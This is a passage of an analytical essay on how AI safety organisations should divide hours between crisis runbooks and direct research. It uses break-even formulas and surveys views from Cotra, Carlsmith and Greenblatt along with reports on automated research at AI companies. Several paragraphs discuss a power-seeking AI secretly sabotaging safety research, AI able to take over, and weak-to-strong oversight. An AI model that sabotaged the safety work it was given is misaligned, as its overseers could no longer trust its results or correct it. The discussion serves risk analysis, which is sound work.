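Several proposals go far beyond a runbook. Mengesha suggests a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would maintain a set of crisis scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would then look for gaps, such as a company whose plan relies on a cloud provider that has made no arrangements to help. Participants with good plans might find it easier to win government contracts. Participants might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

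Chatham House wants international rapid-response teams of technical experts. They would most likely be based in the existing network of AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that study and test advanced models. The teams could start among allies that already share intelligence. Chatham House also recommends draft treaties with parts that governments can adapt to the crisis, and private channels between decision-makers, like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, sees an opportunity for Canada to lead on emergency preparedness.

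An opinion piece in The Progressive (2026) calls for U.S. legislation "on the shelf" and for advance legal authority to shut down a dangerous AI system as soon as a crisis begins. It criticizes California for giving companies fifteen days to report a catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues note that the state's law also requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which the opinion piece leaves out. But a quick report is of limited use if the officials who receive it have no power to act.

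A small version of the registry might not take many hours. If 30 organisations each spent 100 hours a year on filings and exercises, that would total 3,000 hours, less than two people working full-time for a year. These figures are guesses, and they leave out the time needed to review the plans and to become able to carry them out. A company can write "shut down every copy of the model" in a minute, but building and testing a way to do it could take months. Treaties and new legal powers would take far longer. Planning that includes this work takes enough people and money to compete with direct safety work.

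### What the premium buys

Preparing a runbook as insurance mainly takes time from people who have other important work. METR's trouble with hiring showed that more money doesn't easily replace that time.

The researcher also has to keep spending hours on the plan, because plans go out of date. The United States published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and released a draft update in December 2024, according to Matthews in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. An AI organisation that waited eight years between updates would have a plan written for very different systems.

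Household insurance is affordable partly because most houses don't burn down in the same year, so premiums from many people can cover the losses of a few. An AI crisis could hit every safety organisation at once, leaving none with spare staff to help the others. Organisations can still save time by sharing plans. If 50 of them each spend 40 hours on the same runbook for a hacking wave, that is 2,000 hours on one crisis. If they shared a contact list and divided the crises among themselves, the same hours would cover much more.

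Planning also differs from insurance in how it helps. An insurer sends money after a loss, but a runbook only helps its owners limit the damage or win better policies. Even that requires people who are available, recognize the crisis and carry out the runbook well.

Stix and colleagues' three degrees of loss of control show roughly when crisis planning could help. It helps most with bounded loss of control, when the damage is serious but people can still act. If the system merely deviates, its operators can probably deal with it as an ordinary fault, and if everyone dies, nobody is left to follow the plan. Most of the concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues found in the literature are of the bounded kind, but the disasters researchers describe most concretely may not be the most likely.

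Even in a bounded crisis, people could argue about whether to use the plan, as they could over a fire insurance policy that didn't define a fire. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

The hardest thing to work out is whether the protection planning offers justifies the hours it takes. Fire insurers can base premiums on counts of houses and fires and on repair costs, but nobody has a comparable record for AI crises. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found no common definition of loss of control, so researchers can't yet agree on what to count. Stix's team also declines to estimate how likely the scenarios are.

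The argument that loss of control will probably happen eventually doesn't show how much work a plan is worth, because that also depends on how soon it is likely to happen. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance takes about 690 years to reach 50%, compared with less than seven years if it is 10% a year. Loss of control is likely eventually in both cases, but a plan that someone has to update twice a year is much more worthwhile in the second.

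Many industry insiders told Axios in October 2026 that they expected a major event sooner, within six to twelve months (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). This forecast is a reason to take the risk seriously, but an insurer would want a record of past events.

A count of past crises wouldn't be enough to estimate a plan's value, because someone would also need to know how the crisis would have gone without the plan. davekasten reports that some people found planning inspired by his memo very helpful in the smaller OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than an insurer's record of claims. People can't look up the right value for a plan, but they can still put their own guesses into a break-even calculation.

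A poor estimate of the risk matters little for a one-day checklist, but it could lead governments to spend far too much or far too little on a permanent international response body.

### Is an imperfect plan worse than none?

davekasten's preference for an imperfect plan over none sits badly with his own example of Iraq. Officials had an answer ready, and its being ready made it easier to choose.

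But people without a written plan also bring preconceptions to a crisis, because they fall back on old experience and habits, as officials did with Iraq. A written plan, if shared, lets colleagues find mistakes before anyone acts on them. Someone reading the researcher's runbook in April can point out that she has assumed the wrong attacker or left out the agency that would lead the response.

Other groups will have plans too. Curi reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic event, most likely a cyberattack. They know regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to shape the laws that American leaders turn to after such an event, so they spend much of their effort educating members of Congress. OpenAI told Axios that its exercises cover a range of possibilities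 and don't treat any as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

If the researcher has nothing to send to the Senate committee, its staff may use a company's draft. Even an imperfect bill from her would improve on that outcome if it were good enough to give them a real choice. This is a strong reason to have policy proposals ready, but a weaker reason to write the rest of the runbook, since a detailed schedule for her own team won't influence the committee.

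Direct work can do harm too. In a 2025 talk, *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, the researcher Tegan Maharaj, who no longer thinks it might be possible to avoid every AI disaster, warned that work on alignment and oversight can also make AI systems more capable, and that bad actors can use the results of safety tests to improve their own systems. She prefers measures with little risk of their own, such as warning systems, drills and working human backups. Training hospital staff to work without an AI system, for example, does little to help anyone build a more dangerous one. She doubts that people will use an off switch without human backups, because shutting the AI down would cost too much. Legal power to shut down AI systems is riskier, because a government could abuse it. Chatham House therefore wants emergency powers to have defined triggers, judicial limits and public scrutiny.

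Mengesha argues that an imperfect system for coordination now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions need practice. Building capacity can be slow, and countries still lag behind their commitments under the International Health Regulations, which oblige them to report outbreaks. That is a good reason to start early, but it also shows that a signed plan is little evidence that a country is ready. Mengesha warns that organisations could treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation, or promise actions they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out.

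An imperfect plan does less harm when people can easily correct it. A wrong number in a contact list means the researcher has to make another phone call, and a missing task leaves her about where she would have been without the plan. A poorly targeted law, however, could stay in force for years. She can keep a rough contact list, but she should ask lawyers and engineers to criticise her draft bill before a crisis gives Congress a reason to pass it quickly.

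## The view that most safety work will be done later, by AI

People who hold a third view expect AI systems to do most of the research on AI safety, quickly and close to the arrival of transformative AI. They judge human work today, such as the governance researcher's paper or runbook, by how much it will help when that happens.

If they are right, much of today's direct work will lose value because AI systems will be able to redo it in a fraction of the time. Preparation will become more valuable, but a runbook is a small part of the preparation this group wants. Most of it is research tools, access to models and other things that take years to put in place.

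The leading AI companies hold a version of this view. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy in 2024, told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their published safety plans that AI systems will do a growing share of the safety work.

### Preparing people for the last few years

Eli Tyre doesn't argue for the premise of his 2021 post, that most alignment work will come at the very end. He asks what would follow from it, and answers that the main job in 2021 was to equip whoever would be working on the problem then. Besides early study, quick use of new tools and proper rest, he would prepare:

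- positions close to the most advanced AI development, so that researchers can get their methods built into real systems
- practice at fast experiments on capable models, since most alignment research in 2021 was theoretical
- better research methods and working habits
- a week or a month each year in which researchers try to be as productive as possible whatever it costs, for example by paying someone to be on hand all day to talk through problems
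- the steadiness to make hard decisions without panic or self-deception.

Researchers now routinely run experiments on capable models, so the second item has become ordinary direct work. The list is also about preparing people rather than AI systems. If AI systems do most of the research, someone who spent years learning a field will still be useful for directing them, but how useful depends on how much direction the systems need.

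Access to AI labour may be the hardest item to secure. Cotra thinks outsiders will probably still be able to buy good AI labour when crunch time begins, but a company with a large lead might keep its best model to itself, or charge a very high price because it would rather use its chips to train the next one. She suggests that a funder could hold shares in companies such as Nvidia, which would probably rise along with the price of computing power. The funder could also own chips, rent them out in normal times and take them back in crunch time, though it would still need a deal to run the latest models on them. These arrangements would take too long to make in the first week of a crisis.

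### Spending months to save days

A writer who posts as Strawberry Calm gives a bolder version of the argument, in which 90% of the real safety work falls in early crunch time. This is the period after a company trains its first model capable of causing a catastrophe and before it starts using that model internally. Each day of waiting might cost the company a billion dollars of revenue, with competitors close behind, and the company might have far fewer safety researchers than the whole field has now. If those researchers' time will be that scarce, other people should be willing to spend months now to save them days, or even hours.

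Strawberry Calm uses this view to defend the experiments that researchers already run, though it sounds like an argument for planning. Today's models are a poor stand-in for the dangerous ones, so the exact results mean little. But the experiments still give a rough idea of which technique to try first, produce reusable software, and show who is good at what. Strawberry Calm compares running them to soldiers training with laser tag before a real battle.

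Spending months now to save days in crunch time is worthwhile only if the preparation helps many people. Suppose an engineer spends 60 working days building testing software that later saves 50 researchers three days each. That saves 150 researcher-days, so the project breaks even at a 40% chance that the researchers use it. If it helps only five of them, it saves at most 15 days, and a day in crunch time would have to be worth at least four days now for the project to break even.

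One reader thought weak experiments could do harm, because someone who learns the wrong lesson from them may enter crunch time confident and mistaken, and overlook a fatal problem. Strawberry Calm accepted this, but thought that experienced researchers know how little the numbers mean and that junior ones are more likely to read too much into them. Someone else suspected that experienced researchers also read too much into their results, because their experiments often don't measure what they think they measure.

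Another reader believed that particularly good research now could replace research in crunch time one for one, so it wouldn't need to be justified as practice. Another objection was that there may be no distinct crunch time. If a company keeps swapping models and tools in and out of a larger system, its staff may not notice that the system has become dangerous until long afterwards, and there will have been no pause between training and use in which to do the safety work.

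Someone also asked how present experiments compare with policy work that would help safety teams cooperate or give them more time. That comparison could favour the governance researcher's paper, because a rule requiring companies to test a model for an extra month before using it internally would add more time than most software could save.

### How much extra research time readiness could add

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made a rough estimate of how much AI could help. He considers a future in which, within four years, companies build AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all computer-based work. Before then, AI might let the field do research three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another.

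A year at three times the normal speed gives two extra years of research, and a year at ten times the speed gives nine, for a total of 11. Greenblatt assumes that half of this is lost to delays in fitting AI into real projects, precautions against AI that people don't trust, and the particular difficulty of speeding up safety work. That leaves 5.5, which he rounds to six. He calls these assumptions quite optimistic.

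Preparation could recover some of the lost half. Each percentage point of loss avoided saves 0.11 years of the field's research, or 66 person-years with about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety work. A team of ten that spent a year on preparation and reduced the loss from 50% to 49% would save more than six times the work it put in.

The return depends heavily on the speeds. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If research runs at 1.5 times the normal speed in the first year and three times in the second, the two years give only 2.5 extra years before losses. One point is then worth 15 person-years, and the same team gets back 1.5 times its effort.

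Most of the gain also comes from the systems that people have least reason to trust. Greenblatt attributes about five of his six extra years to the AI that makes research ten times as fast, and warns that companies would need good evidence that it wasn't sabotaging their safety work. Without it, they would gain only about one year. Research on how to check an AI's work may therefore be the most valuable preparation, and it counts as direct safety work. A written plan would help mainly with organisational delays, such as the weeks a company might spend deciding who can move staff and computing power to safety.

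### Whether human and AI research add or multiply

How much today's research will matter depends on how it combines with the research AI does later. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 forum post, describes two simple possibilities.

In the first, total research is the sum of what people and AI systems produce. Suppose people produce 100 units before crunch time and AI systems produce 10,000 during it. If people do 10% more now, the total rises from 10,100 to 10,110, an increase of only about 0.1%.

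In the second case, people direct the AI systems and judge their results, so the output depends on how well people understand the subject. Suppose their understanding scores 100, and each point lets them get 100 units of useful research out of the AI, for a total of 10,000. If they raise their understanding by 10%, the total becomes 11,000. The extra effort adds 1,000 units, compared with ten in the additive case.

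Now suppose people spend the same effort on preparation, and this lets AI systems start safety work one week earlier in a 50-week crunch time. At 200 units a week, the gain is about 200 units in either case. That is 20 times the gain from doing more research if outputs add, but only a fifth of it if outputs multiply. The numbers are invented, but which option ranks higher depends on how much human judgement AI research will need, and people disagree about that.

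One commenter on the post says he gets useful answers from language models only on questions he could almost answer himself, because he can then tell which answers are wrong. That supports the multiplicative model, though it is one person's experience. He also suspects that some people's competence has a negative value, so AI helps them go wrong faster.

Another commenter doubted that human supervision would limit research for long. He expected the bigger problem to be that nobody could safely use the strongest models. He recommended scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to check systems that may be more capable than people, such as monitoring a model's reasoning or having two models debate. Progress there would help with every research problem at once. Someone replied that nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe well enough to say that oversight makes a stronger model as safe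 as a weaker one, and that learning to measure it would require basic research on the subject.

### Whether AI can be trusted with the work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the broader strategy "AI for AI safety". He describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI helps companies build still better AI. In the other, people use AI they can safely control to improve safety research, risk forecasts and ways to slow development. These improvements let them safely use more capable AI. The second loop has to keep pace with the first or restrain it.

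Carlsmith calls the best time to do this the "sweet spot", when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety a great deal but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. A pause at that stage is worth more than an earlier one, because AI can help with safety work during it. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as a reason to race to that stage, because earlier restraint might make later restraint easier, and people have good reason to doubt anyone who promises to slow down at the last moment.

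He also takes seriously the possibility that the sweet spot is too short to use or doesn't exist. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad. A power-seeking AI may sabotage safety research while doing honest work on everything else. And any AI able to help enough may already be able to take over.

The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, are much more pessimistic. As Carlsmith describes their position in early 2024, they thought people would first have to make themselves smarter, for example by running human minds on computers, and only then try to solve alignment. That would require a very long halt in AI development. If they are right, preparing to hand research over to AI is wasted effort, and hours spent making a halt possible are worth far more.

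In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that AI can take over some kinds of alignment research much sooner than others. People are fairly good at judging experiments, which look like normal science, but worse at judging conceptual research, which they may only be able to check by thinking about it. He would have AI do a huge amount of experimental work first, much of it on better ways to evaluate the rest of the research.

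Carlsmith's practical worries also suggest work that researchers can do now. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work for an AI to learn from and few experts to correct it. A good paper written now can therefore also serve as training material, even if an AI could later reproduce its findings in an hour. Someone also has to do the dull work of building software and interfaces for automated research. A commenter on *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* thought this could take more than two years. Coding agents have probably shortened that, but anyone who waits for the ideal model before starting will still lose part of the period when that model is most useful.

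### How far automation has come

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment that provides the best direct evidence on safety research. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weaker model's own performance and the stronger model's performance when trained on correct answers, and asked how much of it better supervision methods could close. Two people closed 23% of it in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power.

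The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Much of alignment research has no score to improve, so the result is weaker evidence about that work than about research that has one.

People are still better at choosing what to work on and which results to believe, but that advantage may be shrinking. Anthropic also collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked AI models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This suggests that the multiplicative model could fit present research but stop fitting it within a few years. The test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement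 overall, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had gone wrong.

Anthropic published broader figures in September 2026. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that a person sets a broad goal, Claude does most of the work, and people supervise and make the final decision. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude investigated how the company carried out a sample of about 15,000 tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. The increase since February is too large to dismiss, but the exact figure of 26% depends on a model's judgement of whether Claude led the work or only helped with it.

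Other companies report similar limits. According to 吕, OpenAI announced in early September that it had built an automated research intern, but the system was weakest at deciding what to do, and people often had to step in on tasks longer than four hours. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit design that Google has included in its next generation of AI chips. The design is a real contribution to building AI, on a problem whose answer engineers can readily check.

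Outsiders can see only part of this. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal evidence that autumn. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. A plan that starts when AI begins to automate AI research could therefore start late, even if the planner follows every public report.

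Capable AI helps safety only if companies use it for safety. Cotra thinks that if the companies' plan fails, the most likely reason is that they won't have moved enough AI labour from making AI more capable to making it safe. She imagined a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very smart workers and only 100 of them on safety. 吕 reports that in one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing power for safety, or about 12% if one counts only research driven by AI. These shares probably understate the effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a large model. They are well above the 0.1% in Cotra's example but don't amount to a large-scale shift to safety.

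### What to do before AI can do it

Cotra suggests working now on whatever has a long lead time, meaning calendar time that extra labour can't remove, and on whatever AI will be worst at when it becomes useful. Her main examples are physical infrastructure and social consensus. AI might design a better mask in a day, but someone still has to build the factories and fill the warehouses. It might also draft a workable agreement between the United States and China, but officials from both countries would have to meet and accept it. The idea of such a treaty can also take years to become familiar enough for anyone to pursue it.

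Even some purely intellectual work has a lead time. If a solution needs several insights in sequence, 100 AI systems can look for the first one together, but none can start on the second until somebody finds the first.

Applied to the kinds of work in this debate, the test gives roughly these answers:

| Work | What limits it | When to spend human hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks of masks and vaccines | Factories and storage | Now |
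| Familiarity with the idea of a treaty | Years of public discussion | Now |
| Safety experiments with clear scores | Mostly computing power | Later, unless people need the results to trust the AI |
| Moral philosophy | No agreed way to judge an answer | Disputed |
| The text of a runbook | A few days of writing | Late, except for the parts AI can't supply |

Cotra's test has a weakness, which is that work AI will do badly is a good use of human hours only if people can do it in time. Philosophy is an example. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* considers problems that would remain even if AI systems did what their developers wanted, such as how to treat AI systems that may have feelings. It argues that AI will be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so by default AI will improve itself to the point where humans no longer control events before anyone solves these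 problems. By Cotra's test, that is a reason for people to start on them now. But the same post predicts no meaningful human progress on them in the next ten years if transformative AI arrives in that time, and it favors a pause in development.

Cotra thinks people should start before crunch time. She wants safety groups to keep testing which of their tasks AI can already do. She also wants companies to gradually raise the share of AI labour they spend on safety, because a large corporation is unlikely to make one enormous change at the critical moment. She thinks governments need to start early too, because regulators will be much slower than companies if procurement rules keep them from using AI while companies use it freely.

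Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy, would have needed a plan for approving large spending on AI labour. A junior employee there usually proposed a grant and persuaded two to four layers of managers. Nobody would want to approve a billion dollars that way, and Cotra didn't know what process should replace it. Working one out in advance might take a few dozen hours and save weeks.

Organisations can also improvise. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its foundation could no longer pay many of the grants it had promised. Cotra, who had never made a grant, then made about 50 in roughly six weeks, which was too fast to look into any of them deeply. That may be acceptable for ordinary grants, but it is a poor way to spend a billion dollars.

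### Plans that AI can draft

If AI is going to do the research, it can also write the plans, and it may be better at writing them than at carrying them out. Cotra points out that a reader can approve or reject a policy paper in minutes, which makes it easy to train an AI to write good ones. Training an AI to manage thousands of people for a year is much harder because the feedback comes slowly. But an AI trained on quick approval may write plans that look good and fail in use.

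Fast AI drafting changes which of the governance researcher's 40 hours are worth spending early. In the earlier example, she spent ten hours on contacts and decision rules, and the other 30 on details that had only a 6% chance of fitting the crisis. Suppose an AI can write those details in an hour once a crisis has begun, and she needs two hours to check them. The details will then fit the actual attack, and she will have 30 hours for her paper now.

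Keeping a plan up to date also takes less time with AI help. If an AI cuts each six-monthly update from five hours to one, two years of updates take four hours rather than 20. This makes having a plan more worthwhile, but weakens the case for writing a detailed one long before anyone needs it.

An AI can't replace all of the first ten hours. It can find a Senate aide's phone number, but it can't make the aide trust the researcher. Her colleagues have to agree on who has the authority to speak for their organisation, even if an AI suggests someone, and they will find that harder on the night of a disaster. A bill that an AI drafts in an hour also still needs criticism from lawyers and engineers before Congress sees it.

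The AI might not be available, either. A wave of hacking could take the service down, and if a lab has lost control of a model, the researcher may not want that model or a closely related one to write the response. For those crises, she needs a one-page plan that she wrote herself and can read offline.

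## How to put a value on an hour of planning

The governance researcher now has three pieces of advice about her 40 hours, from people who make different guesses about how likely a crisis is and how much a plan would help. If she writes those guesses down in a common unit, she can see which of them change how she should spend the hours.

One formula is enough to state all three views:

Net value = p × u × G + B − C

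- p is the chance that the crisis she planned for comes before the plan goes out of date.
- u is the chance, if that crisis comes, that her colleagues use the plan and that it fits what is happening.
- G is how much more they achieve with the plan than they would by improvising.
- B is the benefit to their present work, which they get even if no crisis comes.
- C is the time they spend on the plan, including updates and meetings.

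G, B, C and the net value are measured in hours of her organisation's ordinary direct work. A net value of 100 means that planning did as much good as 100 extra hours of that work.

p depends on how long the plan stays usable. If the chance of the crisis is about 16% a year, it is about 30% over two years but less than 9% over six months. A plan that goes out of date after six months because nobody updates it therefore has a much lower p than one kept current for two years.

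Without a runbook, the researcher's colleagues would still improvise, as Ajeya Cotra did with grants after FTX collapsed. G is only what a plan would add to that kind of effort. It is easy to overstate because people tend to compare having a plan with doing nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose, with illustrative figures, that the researcher's organisation has ten people who together work 40,000 hours in two years. She could write a runbook alone in 40 hours, but it takes the organisation 200 because her colleagues also read it, argue about it and agree on their roles. They then update it three times, at 50 hours each. The total is 350 hours, or just under 1% of their time.

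They put p at 0.3 and u at 0.25, and assume no benefit to present work. The chance that the runbook ever helps is then 0.3 × 0.25, or 7.5%. To break even, it has to save or add about 4,670 hours (350 ÷ 0.075) when it does help, more than 13 times the 350 hours they spent on it.

Whether a runbook could achieve that depends on how much an hour of work is worth during the crisis. Suppose the crisis takes 1,000 staff hours, or 100 per person. If each of those hours is worth ten ordinary ones, the team's crisis work is worth 10,000 ordinary hours, and the runbook has to improve it by 47%. The team would have to get as much done in 1,000 hours with the runbook as in 1,470 hours of improvising. If each crisis hour is worth 50 ordinary ones, a 9% improvement is enough.

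| Chance that people use the plan and it fits (u) | Ordinary hours per crisis hour | Break-even G, in ordinary hours | Improvement needed in crisis work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 4,670 | 47% |
| 25% | 50 | 4,670 | 9% |
| 5% | 10 | 23,330 | 233% |
| 5% | 50 | 23,330 | 47% |

A 9% improvement seems easy to reach if the runbook spares people a morning of looking for phone numbers and arguing about who is in charge. A 47% improvement is plausible for a team that would otherwise lose several days to confusion. A 233% improvement would require the team to get more than three times as much done, and it is hard to see how a runbook could achieve that.

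Benefits to present work count in full, because the team doesn't have to multiply them by the small chance that the plan helps. Suppose writing the runbook prompts them to fix a gap in their ordinary work, which is worth 100 hours. The break-even G then falls from 4,670 to about 3,330. The runbook would have to add another 1,330 hours to their crisis work to be worth the same 100 hours in expectation.

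The formula leaves out the harm a plan can do. If there is also a 10% chance, given a crisis, that the team follows a runbook that doesn't fit the situation and wastes the equivalent of 2,000 ordinary hours, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.1 × 2,000, or 60 hours. This raises the break-even G to about 5,470, which makes the runbook somewhat harder to justify, but it matters much less than a fall in u from 25% to 5%.

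### Where the three views disagree

Each view corresponds to a different set of inputs. The numbers below are again invented, but they follow the arguments that each group makes.

| View | p | u | G | B | C | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work should come first | 0.15 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 0 | 350 | −275 |
| Planning is cheap insurance | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5,000 | 100 | 350 | +550 |
| AI will do most safety work later | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2,000 | 0 | 100 | +220 |

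People who put direct work first think many different crises are possible, so they give each one a low probability. They also expect that a detailed plan won't fit the crisis that happens, which lowers u. In this example, they agree with the planners about how much a plan would help if it fitted and people used it. The two groups reach opposite conclusions because those who put direct work first think the chance of that happening is 1.5%, while the planners think it is 16%.

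Supporters of direct work can also dispute C. The formula counts each hour of planning as one ordinary hour, but the people who know whom to call are often senior, and their time is worth more. If each of the 350 hours is worth five ordinary hours, C is 1,750 and the break-even G rises to 23,330. This weakens the case for planning as much as a fall in u to 5% would.

People who expect AI to do most of the safety work have reason to think a plan would add less, because AI would help improvisers too, so G falls to 2,000 in the table. AI could also write the details during the crisis, so the team spends only 100 hours in advance. This smaller plan has a lower net value than the planners' runbook, but it returns 3.2 hours for each hour spent, compared with about 2.6 for the runbook. The team can then spend the other 250 hours on research tools or access to models.

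But someone in this group who would spend months now to save days in crunch time must think that crisis hours are worth far more than ordinary ones, which raises G. The belief that AI will soon redo much of today's research also raises G, because it makes ordinary hours worth less, so any gain in a crisis is worth more of them. The third view can therefore support much more preparation than the table suggests, if people can find preparation that saves time in a crisis.

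When the answer is this close, learning more about the inputs can be worth more than deciding right away whether to plan. Suppose u is 0.25 and G is 5,000, and the team thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. If they write the runbook without finding out which, the expected net value is 25 hours. If they find out first, they can write it only when p is 0.5, when it is worth 275 hours. The expected value is then 137.5 hours, so finding out is worth up to about 110 hours of their time. In practice nobody can learn p with certainty, but an afternoon with people who follow AI incidents closely takes far less time than that.

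The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about u, and tabletop exercises provide some about G. Estimates of the chance of the crisis have to come from forecasts.

### Why the first 50 hours are worth more than the thousandth

A plan with positive net value is better than no plan, but how long it should be depends on the value of one more hour of planning.

Suppose the next hour of planning is worth 500 ÷ (50 + h), where h is the number of hours the team has already spent planning. The formula is invented, but it has the right general shape, because each hour of planning is worth less than the one before.

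| Hours already spent | Value of the next hour, in ordinary hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 5 |
| 200 | 2 |
| 450 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 |

The first 50 hours of planning are worth about 350 ordinary hours, and the last 50 of 1,000 are worth about 24. If the team stops after 450 hours, it is about 700 hours ahead. If it continues to 1,000, it is still about 520 hours ahead, so the plan looks like a success even though the last 550 hours reduced its lead by 180 hours.

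As in the researcher's own 40 hours, later additions to a plan have a lower u because they fit few crises, while the early work fits most. A longer plan also takes longer to update and is harder to use. Someone who opens a 60-page document on the night of a disaster may not find the right page.

Research on ordinary business planning offers some evidence of this. The University of Edinburgh Business School (2018) describes a study that followed about 1,000 would-be company founders in the United States from 2005 to 2011. Three months was the best amount of time to spend on a business plan. According to SmartCompany, an Australian business publication, spending that long raised the chance of creating a viable business by 12%, but the researchers, Greene and Hopp, found that spending longer was futile, mostly because the plan's information went out of date. In their journal paper, *In pursuit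 of time*, they argue for a curved relationship between time spent on a plan and success.

The comparison with AI crises is loose. Three months on the calendar could mean 20 hours of work or 500. Founders who plan for three months may also differ in other ways from those who plan for a year, and those differences may explain the gap in success. Founders also intend to carry out their plans, whereas a crisis team hopes never to need one. The study is still useful evidence that plans can stop improving quite early, even when people intend to act on them.

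Direct work has diminishing returns too. The best split is where the next hour is worth the same in planning and in direct work. At any other split, the team gains by moving an hour to whichever is worth more. With 40,000 hours going to direct work, a few hundred more or less barely change the value of the next one, so the team can treat its value as fixed at one ordinary hour and stop planning at 450 hours.

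Disagreements about the inputs mostly change how many hours of planning are worth doing. If someone thinks a crisis is half as likely, the value of every hour of planning halves, and the best stopping point falls from 450 hours to 200. Someone who thinks a crisis is twice as likely would stop at 950. Planning is not worth doing at all only if its value is a tenth of the original figure or less, because then even the first hour is no better than an ordinary hour of work. People whose estimates differ across this range, from half as likely to twice as likely, can therefore still agree on the first 200 hours.

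A half-finished tabletop exercise, like a half-finished paper, may be worth little, so the team has to compare the whole exercise with the best other use of the same time. But they can still ask whether a second exercise would add as much as the first.

### What models of timing add

Researchers have built more elaborate models of when to work on AI safety. Those below help with two of the researcher's problems, deciding how to treat a crisis that may come early and estimating how quickly the returns to work diminish, though none of them estimates the value of a runbook.

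In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. He started from the premise that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. If so, going from 10 to 100 years of research might raise the chance of solving it by about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of x, the total work people will do before they need the answer, so the value of one more unit of work is proportional to 1/x.

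That gives an hour aimed at early AI an advantage. If AI comes soon, people will have had less time to work on the problem, so x is smaller and each hour counts for more. Cotton-Barratt's first model multiplies three ratios:

Value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (chance of soon ÷ chance of later) × (relevance of soon work ÷ relevance of later work) × (total later work ÷ total soon work)

Relevance measures how well people can direct their work today, given that they see near threats more clearly than distant ones. He collected estimates from colleagues at the institute, and the median ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. They thought AI was much less likely to come soon than later, but by their estimates an hour spent preparing for it to come soon was still about three times as valuable.

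Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work today attracts more work tomorrow. A 1% increase in the total effort so far remains a 1% increase as the field grows, so the benefit no longer depends on when AI arrives. The comparison then depends on how likely each case is and how much work each has already had. With a median ratio of 3 for past work, work on early AI is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, times as valuable as work on later AI. He thought the truth probably lay between his two models, and took them as weak support for more work on early scenarios.

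The estimates behind these results varied widely, from 1.4 to 30 for the ratio of total work alone. Using the lowest answer to each question in the first model, work done soon would be worth about 0.12 times as much as later work. Using the highest answers, it would be worth 153 times as much. Cotton-Barratt also warns that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the conclusions substantially.

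The 2015 inputs are also out of date. Many people in the field now think AI is at least as likely to arrive by 2035, when his "soon" period ends, as after it. If the ratio of those two probabilities were 1 instead of 0.22 and the other inputs stayed the same, soon work would be 15 times as valuable in the first model and three times as valuable in the second. The other inputs have probably changed too, since thousands of people now work on AI risk and much of their work assumes that powerful AI will arrive soon.

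These results support preparing for an early crisis, but that preparation could be direct work. A researcher who expects AI in three years might write a runbook or test safety methods on current models. Cotton-Barratt's 1/x rule can compare these activities only if they address equally important problems and people are equally unsure how hard each problem is. Under those conditions, the rule would favour planning, which has had far fewer hours. If planning had received a hundredth as many, its next hour would be worth 100 times as much. Supporters of direct work would say the rule doesn't apply to a contact list, because making one is an easy task with a limited benefit.

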